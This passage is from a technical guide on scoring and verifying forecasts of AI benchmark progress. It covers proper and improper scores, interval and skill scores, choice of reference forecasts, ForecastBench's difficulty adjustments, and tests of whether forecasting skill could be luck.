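Any probability reported for bin 1 counts only if the outcome is bin 1 or 2. If the forecaster moves it to bin 2, it also counts when the outcome is bin 3, so bin 1 should get nothing. The same reasoning empties bin 5. Let g₂ and g₄ be the reported probabilities of bins 2 and 4, with the remainder on bin 3. The expected score is then

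0.05 ln g₂ + 0.25 ln(1 − g₂) + 0.10 ln g₄ + 0.20 ln(1 − g₄)

This is highest when g₂ = 0.05/0.30 = 1/6 and g₄ = 0.10/0.30 = 1/3, which leaves 1/2 for bin 3.

| Outcome | Believed probability | Probability in the window, honest report | Probability in the window, report of (0, 1/6, 1/2, 1/3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Bin 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Bin 3 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
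| Bin 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Bin 5 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Expected score | | −0.397 | −0.326 |

The false report has the better expected score even though it assigns zero probability to two bins that the forecaster considers 15% likely in total. Someone who cares about the edge at 60 would barely notice, because the reported chance of reaching it falls only from 35% to 33%. But someone preparing for a score of 80 or more would conclude from the report that it can't happen, although the forecaster believes there is a 10% chance.

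The treatment of the end bins can make this much worse. In its *Forecast Evaluation*, the CDC counted the first three bins if the outcome was in the first, and the last three if it was in the last. That makes little difference with 131 bins, but with five, bin 3 falls inside every window, so a forecaster who put 100% on it would get a perfect score whatever happened.

### Coverage of stated intervals

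Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's stated intervals. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time. If coverage over many questions is well below 80%, the intervals were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. If it is well above 80%, they were too wide. With only a handful of questions, either result could be luck.

Binned forecasts need a small adjustment because bins rarely add up to exactly 80%. In Forecast A, the shortest run of bins with at least 80% is bins 2 to 4, which hold 85%. If a verifier picks such a run for each of ten forecasts and the runs hold 88% on average, a calibrated forecaster should cover 8.8 outcomes on average. A verifier who expected eight would wrongly suspect that the intervals were too wide.

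Coverage alone is a poor measure of forecast quality. If more coverage counts as better, a forecaster can get the top score by answering "0 to 100" on every benchmark question. Requiring exactly 80% coverage doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster could answer "0 to 100" on eight questions out of ten and "0 to 1" on the other two, where the record is already above 50. Those intervals would have exactly 80% coverage without conveying any information.

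Even among honest forecasts, the one with better coverage can be the worse forecast. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead FluSight forecasts from two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of the outcomes and KCDE's covered all of them, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to the 80% target. But the two models' intervals were about equally wide on average, and KCDE's were better placed. After allowing for the uncertainty in the forecasts, KCDE was off by 0.25 percentage points on average and SARIMA by 0.35.

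The timing of misses also matters. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* notes that the 50% interval of its combined forecast missed the rise in hospital admissions in November 2023 and the decline in January 2024. Misses are normal for a 50% interval, but these came at turning points, when a good forecast would have been most useful. A verifier of AI forecasts should list the questions on which the intervals missed, in case those were where progress suddenly sped up.

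### The interval score and the weighted interval score

The interval score combines the width of an interval with a penalty for missing. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, it is:

- the width, u − l;
- plus (2/α) × (l − y) if the outcome is below the interval;
- plus (2/α) × (y − u) if the outcome is above it.

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which the interval misses the outcome adds ten points to the score. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point for width, and removes ten if the outcome lies above the interval. Raising the upper end therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 10%, and the same holds for lowering the lower end. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the 80% interval they believe in, with a 10% chance on each side,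 so the score is proper.

Linear interpolation gives 80% intervals of 25 to 80 for Forecast A and 5 to 80 for Forecast B. The table compares them with three other invented intervals for an outcome of 62.7.

| 80% interval | Width | Distance missed by | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 2.7 | 27 | 47 |
| 25 to 80 (Forecast A) | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 5 to 80 (Forecast B) | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
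| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 to 50 | 10 | 12.7 | 127 | 137 |

The interval with the best score missed the outcome, but it was narrow and the miss was small, so it gets credit for being close without any tolerance window. The interval from 40 to 50 is even narrower but scores worse because it missed by more.

A single interval says nothing about the shape of the forecast inside it. The weighted interval score therefore combines the median m with K intervals:

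Weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score k)] / (K + ½)

Here is the calculation for Forecast A with its median and two intervals.

| Part of the forecast | Value | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 52.5 | 10.2 | 0.50 | 5.1 |
| 50% interval | 40 to 68 | 28 | 0.25 | 7.0 |
| 80% interval | 25 to 80 | 55 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Sum | | | | 17.6 |

Dividing 17.6 by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score of 7.0 benchmark points. The continuous ranked probability score for the same forecast was 6.9. The two are close because the first approximates the second, and the approximation improves with more intervals. Forecast B has a weighted interval score of 15.1 and a continuous ranked probability score of 16.0.

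The weighted interval score is useful when forecasters publish quantiles and nobody can agree on sensible bins. Teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths submitted a median and 11 intervals because the numbers varied too much between places and over time for one set of bins. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that FluSight also used the score, together with coverage, for its later forecasts of hospital admissions. Quantiles would also suit METR's time horizons, provided that METR can measure the outcome, because they keep the differences between high forecasts that an open-ended top bin hides.

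The log score can't be calculated from intervals without guessing how the forecaster spread the probability beyond the outermost one. It can also disagree with the weighted interval score about bad misses. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, when the true number turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does slightly better on the log score (−9.37 against −9.69), because its wider spread makes 190 a little less implausible. The second does better on the weighted interval score, where lower is better, by 88.9 to 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile of each forecast would have had 118 beds with the first and 128 with the second. Both are far too few, but the second forecast would have been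 more helpful.

Interval scores, like the continuous ranked probability score, depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose two 80% intervals for time horizons are 1 to 16 hours and 4 to 64 hours, and the outcomes are 32 and 128 hours. Both intervals span four doublings and miss by one, so both score 14 in doublings. In hours they score 175 and 700, so the second question would dominate the average. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues discuss this choice of scale for epidemic forecasts in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Bracher and colleagues prefer the natural scale for deaths, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die is a worse error than forecasting two when four die. That argument is weaker for time horizons, because an extra hour matters less when the horizon is already long.

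### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform tests calibration across the whole forecast distribution, whereas coverage tests it for one interval at a time. For each question, the transform gives the probability the forecaster assigned to values at or below the outcome, so it equals 0.5 when the outcome is the forecast median. If the forecaster is calibrated, a histogram of these values over many questions is roughly flat between 0 and 1.

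When a forecast uses bins, the outcome gives a range instead of a single value. In Forecast A, 65% of the probability lies below bin 4 and 90% lies below its upper edge, so the value is between 0.65 and 0.90. The usual correction spreads the question evenly over that range. In a histogram with five equal bars, three fifths of the range falls in the bar from 0.6 to 0.8, so the verifier adds 0.6 to that bar and the remaining 0.4 to the bar from 0.8 to 1. The verifier then does the same for every other question.

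The histogram's shape shows what went wrong:

- High bars at both ends mean that too many outcomes were in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts were too wide. KCDE had this shape, with hardly any outcomes in the lowest or highest tenth.
- High bars on the right mean that outcomes tended to exceed the forecasts, so the forecasts were too low. High bars on the left mean that they were too high. (Bracher and colleagues give these two the other way round, but a forecast that is too low has most of its probability below the outcome, which produces values near 1.)

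For AI benchmarks, the most useful distinction is between forecasters who underestimate progress and those who overestimate it, because coverage doesn't separate them. A flat histogram shows good calibration but doesn't prove skill.

### Reporting a tolerance alongside a proper score

A tolerance is worth reporting when readers need a figure they can understand or when the outcome is uncertain. "The forecasters put 75% of their probability within one bin of the result" means more to most people than a ranked probability score of 0.4975. The verifier should still rank the forecasters by a proper score, and tell them so before they submit their forecasts, so that nobody has a reason to state more confidence than they have.

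The width of the tolerance window should come from the measurement or the reader's needs, and the verifier has to publish it before the outcome is known. For Gemini 3 Pro's score on the old FrontierMath Tier 4, a tolerance of six points would match Epoch AI's margin. If the bins are unequal, as in Good Judgment Open's question on Humanity's Last Exam, the tolerance should be in points instead of bins. If an outcome is near the end of the scale, the window should be cut off at that end, without applying the CDC's three-bin rule.

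The verifier should publish the share of forecasts within the tolerance together with the share of exact hits and the score of the best constant answer. Reporting how many forecasts were wrong by two bins or more also helps, because a generous tolerance can hide these errors.

A near miss should not get credit if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of a threshold that someone has to act on. For the company that needs security measures at 60, a forecast of 55 was wrong even though it was within ten points of the outcome, 62.7.

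## Measuring skill against base rates and simple references

A skill score compares a forecast's accuracy with that of a reference forecast that takes little knowledge to make. Forecast A's ranked probability score of 0.4975 doesn't include this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the forecaster knew anything that a simple rule would have missed. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research names three usual references: random chance, no change, and climatology, which is the long-run record of how often each outcome occurs.

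### The formula

Skill score = (S − S_ref) / (S_perfect − S_ref)

S is the forecaster's average score, S_ref is the reference's average score on the same questions, and S_perfect is the score of someone who knew every outcome. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and negative scores, which have no lower limit, are worse than the reference. The Heidke score has the same form, with random guessing as the reference.

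A perfect Brier or ranked probability score is 0, so the formula becomes simpler:

- Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of the reference
- Ranked probability skill score = 1 − ranked probability score / ranked probability score of the reference

The Milestone Set has an average Brier score of 0.140. Always forecasting the base rate of 25% would have scored 0.1875, so the skill score against the base rate is 1 − 0.140/0.1875, or 0.25. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so the skill score against that reference is 0.44.

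Both figures are correct, so a skill score can't be interpreted until the verifier names the reference. ForecastBench is a benchmark of how well AI models forecast real events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always saying 50% on this benchmark, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. Always saying 50% is very easy to beat on questions like whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

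Even the sign of Forecast A's skill depends on the reference. In the table, the record was in bin 2 at the time of the forecast, and the outcome was bin 4. The trend forecast is invented.

| Reference | Probabilities of bins 1 to 5 | Ranked probability score | Skill of Forecast A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.000 | +0.75 |
| Equal bins | 0.20 each | 0.600 | +0.17 |
| Equal bins from the current record upwards | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.33 |
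| Trend | 0, 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.1325 | −2.75 |

The two middle rows differ only in bin 1. A best score doesn't fall unless somebody revises the benchmark, so the result could no longer land in bin 1. A reference that puts 20% there is needlessly weak. Metaculus uses equal probabilities as the reference for its Baseline score, which for a numerical question means a flat distribution over the whole range. If the question writer extends that range into values nobody expects, everyone's Baseline score improves.

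The table covers a single question. For a real record, the verifier averages the scores over all questions first and divides afterwards.

The size of an improvement is just as easy to misread. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office revenue. On sports, the market gained 0.4 percentage points, while a model that used both teams' records gained only 0.8 points over one that used only which team was at home. The market therefore added half as much as the teams' records did, which makes the 3% gain look much more impressive.

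### Why AI milestones have no climatology

Weather forecasters can look up their reference. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* says that the standard is often a 30-year average. Flu seasons also return every year, and their history can be hard to beat. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, compared 14 models with a forecast based on past seasons. Nine models beat it on national illness levels one week ahead, three did so four weeks ahead, and only one did so on the week the season began. (What they call "forecast skill" is the average log score turned back into a probability, so it isn't relative to any reference.)

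An AI milestone, such as the best score on a benchmark first passing 60, happens only once, so its own history provides no frequency to use as a base rate. Forecasters can estimate one from other benchmarks, but these differ in difficulty, and designers often make new benchmarks harder because models have mastered the old ones.

AI progress isn't stationary either, meaning its typical pace changes over time. Climate forecasters have a mild version of this problem. Barnston (2010) found that seasonal forecasts were more skilful for temperature than for rainfall, partly because forecasters correctly favoured above-normal temperatures in a warming climate. Similarly, if AI progress speeds up, a forecaster who always predicts larger gains than the historical average will appear skilful even if they can't predict which benchmarks will improve more than others.

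### Substitutes for a base rate

The closest substitute for climatology is the frequency in a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. Suppose that 12 earlier benchmarks also had a record between 20 and 40 at the start of a year. A year later, four were in bin 2, four in bin 3, three in bin 4 and one in bin 5. Those shares have a ranked probability score of 0.5625 for Forecast A's outcome, which gives the forecaster a skill of +0.12. Suppose also that the four most recent of these benchmarks ended with one in bin 3, two in bin 4 and one in bin 5. If only those four are the reference, its score is 0.125 and the forecaster's skill is −2.98. Either class is defensible because the larger one is less noisy and the smaller one better reflects the current pace, so the verifier has to choose before the outcome is known.

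For questions about dates, a verifier can base the reference forecast on how long earlier benchmarks took from launch to saturation, the point where scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Suppose ten benchmarks have saturated: three in less than two years, four in two to three years, and three in more than three. If a new benchmark has lasted two years, the three fastest cases no longer apply, and its chance of saturating in the third year is 4/7, or 57%. This estimate leaves out benchmarks that have not saturated. If five of those have lasted more than three years, the chance falls to 4/12, or 33%.

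An even simpler reference assumes a constant hazard, which the verifier estimates by dividing the number of events by the total time spent waiting for them. If the 15 benchmarks were open for a combined 50 years and ten became saturated, the rate λ is 0.2 a year. The probability of saturation within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is 18% for one year and 45% for three. This method also uses the waiting time of the unsaturated benchmarks, and it works for any deadline. However, it assigns the same probability to a benchmark on which the best model scores 5% and one on which it scores 85%.

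For a milestone with no precedent, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of the event in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it happened in n trials. The rule assumes that every underlying rate was equally likely before any trials. If nobody has reached a milestone in the four years since its benchmark appeared, the rule gives a chance of 1/6, or 17%, for the next year. Counting from the start of AI research about 70 years ago lowers this to 1/72, or 1.4%. The unit of time also matters when the history is short. After one year without the event, the rule gives 1/3 for the following year if each year is a trial, but 12/25, or 48%, if each month is. Because the result depends so much on these choices, Laplace's rule works better as a check against extreme probabilities than as a reference for measuring skill.

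A forecast of no change is a strong reference over short periods. Suppose a record falls in one month out of ten. Always giving a 0% chance that it will fall this month has an average Brier score of 0.10, close to the 0.09 for always answering 10% and far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Over a year, the chance that the record falls at least once is 72% if the months are independent, and the no-change forecast has an average Brier score of 0.72. Its log score also becomes minus infinity if the record falls even once, because it gave that outcome a probability of zero.

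Trend extrapolation is usually much harder to beat, but its forecast depends on the scale used. If the record was 10 two years before the outcome and 34 one year before, a straight line gives 58, in bin 3. Multiplying by 3.4 again gives 116, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. A straight line in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100, gives 70, in bin 4. Extrapolation produces a single value, so the verifier has to spread the probability across the bins around it, preferably according to how far the same method missed on earlier benchmarks.

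ForecastBench is a real example of how much the scale matters. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended a straight line through the best models' Brier scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In a later post, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds obtained March 2027 from Brier scores and May 2027 from a rescaled version of the same scores. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that models had probably reached parity with superforecasters, earlier than all three central estimates but within their intervals. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the comparison because the human forecasts dated from July 2024.

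The last substitute is the crowd's forecast, such as a market price or the median of other forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) subtracts a forecaster's Brier score from the market's. If the market price implies 60%, the forecaster gives 80% and the event happens, the difference is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Someone who copies the market gets zero. This is a demanding test of whether a forecaster adds information, but the crowd isn't a simple reference. A zero can mean that the forecaster and the market are both excellent or, if the market is thinly traded, that both are poor.

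The choice of reference again makes a large difference to the skill score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, gives the superforecasters' Brier score on 57 market questions as 0.0830 and the market's as 0.1003. The superforecasters' skill is therefore 0.67 against always saying 50%, but only 0.17 against the market.

For benchmark scores, a verifier should report skill against at least two references: a trend forecast with a realistic spread, and equal probabilities over the bins the score could still reach. A forecaster who beats only the equal probabilities probably knows little more than that scores rise, which most readers already know. For dated milestones, waiting times that include milestones not yet reached are a better starting point than a constant hazard, provided there are enough cases.

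### Using only what was known on the forecast date

A reference is fair only if someone could have issued it on the day of the forecast. The Milestone Set's 25% base rate fails this test, because nobody knew it until all 40 questions had resolved.

Taking the base rate from the settled questions usually makes the forecaster look less skilled than taking it from earlier milestones. A constant forecast c has an average Brier score of 0.1875 + (c − 0.25)² on these questions, so the best constant is 25%, which is known only in hindsight. If the base rate from earlier milestones had been 15%, the reference would have scored 0.1975 and the forecaster's skill would be 0.29 instead of 0.25.

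Hamill and Juras (2006) warn in *Measuring forecast skill* that this effect grows as the sample shrinks, and suggest keeping the base-rate data separate from the forecasts being verified. One way is to calculate each question's base rate from all the other questions. This multiplies the reference's Brier score by (n/(n − 1))², which adds 5% with 40 questions and 56% with five. But the other questions may have resolved after the forecast date, so for AI milestones an older set of questions is preferable if one exists.

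Choosing the reference forecast in hindsight can also inflate a forecaster's skill score. A verifier who has seen Forecast A's outcome can pick "no change" as the reference and report a skill of +0.75. To prevent this, the verifier should publish the reference forecasts, as actual probabilities, when the questions open. If forecasters may update later, the verifier has to update the reference on the same dates.

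Crowd forecasts used as references need the same care. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price that is ten days old when their forecasts are due, but it calculates difficulty from a newer price. Across 3,175 questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the newer one. The institute defends its choice by arguing that many of the models can use tools to look up current information. That is reasonable for those models, but a forecaster who simply copied the price in the question would score worse than the reference.

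This also affects Dominus's main result, that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. The test uses adjusted scores, which are relative to the newer price. Many of those forecasters would probably do worse than the older price too, but the count of 442 doesn't establish that.

### False skill from pooled questions

Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two small islands, one warmer than the other, where the weather is unpredictable. A forecaster can do no better than use each island's climate as the forecast, so skill should be zero. But when a verifier pools the forecasts and uses the average climate of both islands as the reference, the forecasts appear skilful, and the apparent skill grows with the difference between the two climates.

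The invented set of 20 benchmark records and 20 dangerous capabilities described earlier has the same problem. Eighteen of the records were broken and two of the capabilities appeared. A forecaster who knows only those two frequencies gives 90% for every record and 10% for every capability, which earns a Brier score of 0.09 in each group. The pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 against the pooled base rate, but zero against each group's own base rate.

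The effect can be large in real data. Hamill and Juras evaluated 25 winters of US rain forecasts using Gilbert's chance-corrected score. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled every location, but about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often it rained heavily enough to count and averaged the groups' scores.

A verifier can correct a Brier skill score either by calculating the reference's score within each group and averaging those scores before dividing, or by calculating a skill score for each group and averaging the results. Both methods give zero in the example above, but they can rank forecasters differently because the first gives more weight to groups whose outcomes are more uncertain.

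Paleka and colleagues illustrate how much this matters with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the 50% questions. Another has no skill on the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The last two columns apply the two corrections.

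| Forecaster | Brier, 50% group | Brier, 5% group | Average Brier | Skill from averaged Brier scores | Average of the groups' skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on even odds | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Someone who wants warning of rare, dangerous capabilities would prefer the first forecaster, even though their average Brier score is worse. Averaging the groups' skill scores corrects this, but the average is unreliable when a group is small. In a group of 20 questions with a base rate of 5%, the skill score may depend on a single event.

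Another solution, from Hamill and Juras, is to redefine the event so that it is equally common in every group. For example, a verifier could ask whether each benchmark's score will rise by more than that benchmark's median yearly gain, instead of whether it will rise by ten points. They also recommend running the reference forecasts through the whole calculation to confirm that their skill is zero, which takes almost no effort.

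### What can go wrong with the ratio

A skill score of 1 is usually unattainable. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that the formula measures progress towards certainty about the outcome, which no forecaster can expect to reach. Suppose every event in a set has a true probability of 70%. The ideal forecaster says 70% each time and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is a skill score of only 0.16 relative to always saying 50%. Although no forecast could improve on that expected score, a reader would conclude that 84% of the possible improvement remained.

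The ratio is also unstable when the reference is nearly perfect. If the reference probability is 2% for events that don't happen and the forecaster's is 5%, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0025. The skill is −5.25, although both probabilities were rightly low and few decisions would depend on the difference.

Even with better-behaved references, small samples bias the ratio downwards. Wheatcroft shows this for two equally good forecasters of a single number, whose errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. Their skill relative to each other should be zero, but its expected value for N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for 100. He also found a bias in simulations with the Brier and log scores, but the plain difference between two scores had none.

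A skill score can be improper even if the score inside it is proper. Suppose that, on one question, the reference forecast is 10% and the forecaster believes the probability is 50%. The reference's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The skill formula divides the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's, so the same squared error lowers the skill score 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster maximizes expected skill by reporting 1/82, or about 1.2%, which gives +0.39, compared with −11.65 for an honest 50%.

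This incentive weakens when the verifier divides one average score by another, since no single outcome then changes the denominator much. It remains in full if the verifier calculates a skill score for each question and averages those. It disappears if the reference forecast gets the same score whatever happens. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 either way, and equal probabilities over K bins score 1 − 1/K whichever bin comes up. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes beating this value as a minimal test of accuracy, and *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses it to put questions with different numbers of options on one scale. Under the ranked probability score, equal probabilities score differently depending on the outcome. With five bins, they score 0.4 if the outcome is the middle bin and 1.2 if it is at either end.

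Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two scores instead of the ratio. Subtracting a reference score that the forecaster can't influence leaves the forecaster's incentives unchanged, and a difference in log scores can still be read directly in bits. However, a Brier difference of 0.02 is large for rare events and small for events with even odds, and skill scores were designed to account for this. Publishing the forecaster's score, the reference's score and their difference lets readers calculate the ratio too.

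### Difficulty-adjusted and crowd-relative scores

When forecasters answer different questions, they can improve their average Brier scores by choosing easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, a forecaster averaging 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%.

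The simplest way to reduce the incentive to skip questions is to subtract the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the preceding 11 forecasts from different people as the crowd forecast. A forecaster who usually beats the crowd still has some incentive to skip questions on which they agree with it, because answering them lowers their average advantage.

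*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* rescales the scores on each question and day to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This makes scores comparable across questions, but when nearly everyone gave the same answer, it turns a trivial disagreement into a large score. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a method from educational testing to estimate each forecaster's expertise and each question's difficulty together, on one scale.

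ForecastBench needed an adjustment because its models and human forecasters had answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the market's Brier score. For questions drawn from datasets, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how all the forecasters did. Suppose the average difficulty is 0.11, and one forecaster scores 0.18 on a question of difficulty 0.20 while another scores 0.04 on a question of difficulty 0.02. Their adjusted scores are 0.18 − 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.09 and 0.04 − 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13, so the first forecaster ranks higher despite a much worse Brier score.

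According to Dominus, the institute tested this adjustment in simulations where the forecasters' true ranking was known. The adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. That is a good reason to adjust when the questions differ, but the adjustment assumes that difficulty affects all forecasters equally. In the live data, Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.07, so forecasters gained an advantage by answering hard questions. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' result.

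The comparison is also indirect. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that its position relative to them was extrapolated through a chain of questions shared with other models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism.

The published score for a fixed set of forecasts can change over time. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50% scores 50. The superforecasters made no new forecasts between April and August, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the average difficulty in the formula rose as other questions settled. A verifier can therefore compare these values only if they come from the same date.

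Kučinskas and colleagues at first called the index strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that, because of the square root, the index for a single question reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and explained that it didn't affect the ranking, since taking the square root of average scores doesn't change their order.

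## Judging whether a score could be luck

The forecaster of the Milestone Set had a hit rate of 60% and a skill score of 0.25 against the base rate. Both figures come from 40 questions, and only ten of the milestones were reached, so another 40 questions of the same kind could easily have given different results. The sampling margin measures how much the results could vary between such sets of questions.

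### Intervals for hit rates

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version takes the observed share p and goes 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side, where n is the number of cases. It fails in small samples. After ten hits in ten events it shrinks to the single value 100%, as if a miss were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

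[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With six hits in ten events, the terms before and after the ± are 0.792 and 0.359, and the divisor is 1.384, so the interval runs from 31% to 83%. Ten hits in ten events would give an interval of 72% to 100%.

Here n is 10, not 40, because only a milestone that arrives can be a hit or a miss. Stephenson uses the same formula and gets a margin of 13 percentage points either way for Finley's hit rate of 55%, because Finley's 2,803 forecasts covered only 51 tornadoes. A verifier needs about 90 milestones that arrived to get a margin of ten points, or about 360 questions if a quarter of the milestones arrive.

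The Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, so uncertainty in either rate makes the score uncertain. Stephenson approximates its standard error as √(H(1 − H)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀), where H and F are the two rates and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of events and non-events. The standard error for the Milestone Set is 0.17, so a score of 0.47 is compatible with true values from about 0.14 to 0.79.

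Still, the forecaster was almost certainly not guessing. Ten "yes" calls placed at random among the 40 questions would have only a 0.7% chance of including six or more of the ten milestones that arrived. This calculation is an exact test, which Stephenson recommends when any cell of the two-by-two table is below five, as two are here.

### Paired tests on the same questions

Beating random "yes" calls is easier than beating a forecaster who always says "no". The forecaster got 80% of the 40 questions right, and a constant "no" got 75%. Both said "no" on 30 questions, so their scores differ only because of the ten where the forecaster said "yes". The forecaster got six of those right and the constant "no" got four.

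If the forecaster and the constant "no" were equally good, each of those ten questions would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to four, in either direction, would be 1 − 252/1,024, or about 0.75. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. A p-value of 0.75 is no evidence that the forecaster beat the constant "no". Eight right out of ten would have given 0.11, and nine 0.02.

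For average scores, the verifier again pairs the forecaster with the reference on each question, but this time subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the reference's. In the Milestone Set, with a constant 25% as the reference, these differences range from −0.43 for a false alarm at 70% to +0.47 for a hit at 70%. Their mean is 0.0475 and their standard deviation is 0.23.

The paired bootstrap estimates how much that mean could vary:

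1. Draw 40 questions at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep both forecasters' scores together for each question drawn.
2. Calculate the mean difference in this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the means.

For the Milestone Set, the range is about −0.02 to 0.12, and roughly one resample in ten has a mean below zero, so a skill score of 0.25 could be luck. The ordinary standard error formula gives a similar answer. The standard error is 0.23/√40, or about 0.037, which puts the mean 1.3 standard errors above zero. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 0.048, because differences in difficulty between questions would count as noise.

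Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 for forecasts made at regular intervals. If someone forecasts a benchmark record one year ahead every quarter, four forecasts are open at any time, and a surprise release affects them all. Neighbouring differences are then correlated, and the test allows for this:

1. Put the score differences in time order and calculate their mean, d̄.
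2. Calculate their variance, γ₀, and the covariance between differences one period apart (γ₁), two periods apart (γ₂) and so on, up to one period less than the forecast horizon.
3. Add these up as V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …).
4. Divide d̄ by √(V/n), and treat a result beyond ±1.96 as significant at the 5% level.

Without correlation, this is nearly the same as the paired calculation above. If the horizon were two periods and neighbouring differences had a correlation of 0.3, V would be 1.6 times as large and the result for the Milestone Set would fall from 1.3 to 1.0. The test suits long series, because eight quarters are too few to estimate covariances well. Many milestone questions also close on the same day, so they have no order. A verifier can first average the differences within each quarter, but that leaves even fewer numbers to test.

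### How many questions are enough

A rough formula for the number of questions needed is

n ≈ 6.2 × s²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference in average Brier scores and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single questions. The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the Milestone Set's difference of 0.0475 were the true one, the verifier would need 6.2 × 0.054/0.00226, or about 150 questions, to detect it reliably.

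Without earlier data, s can be estimated from how far the two forecasters disagree. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that if one forecaster gives an event probability b, the other gives it p, and its true probability is q, the variance of the difference between the two scores is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². With even odds and a typical disagreement of 15 percentage points, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 56 questions, 0.02 takes 348 and 0.01 takes 1,392.

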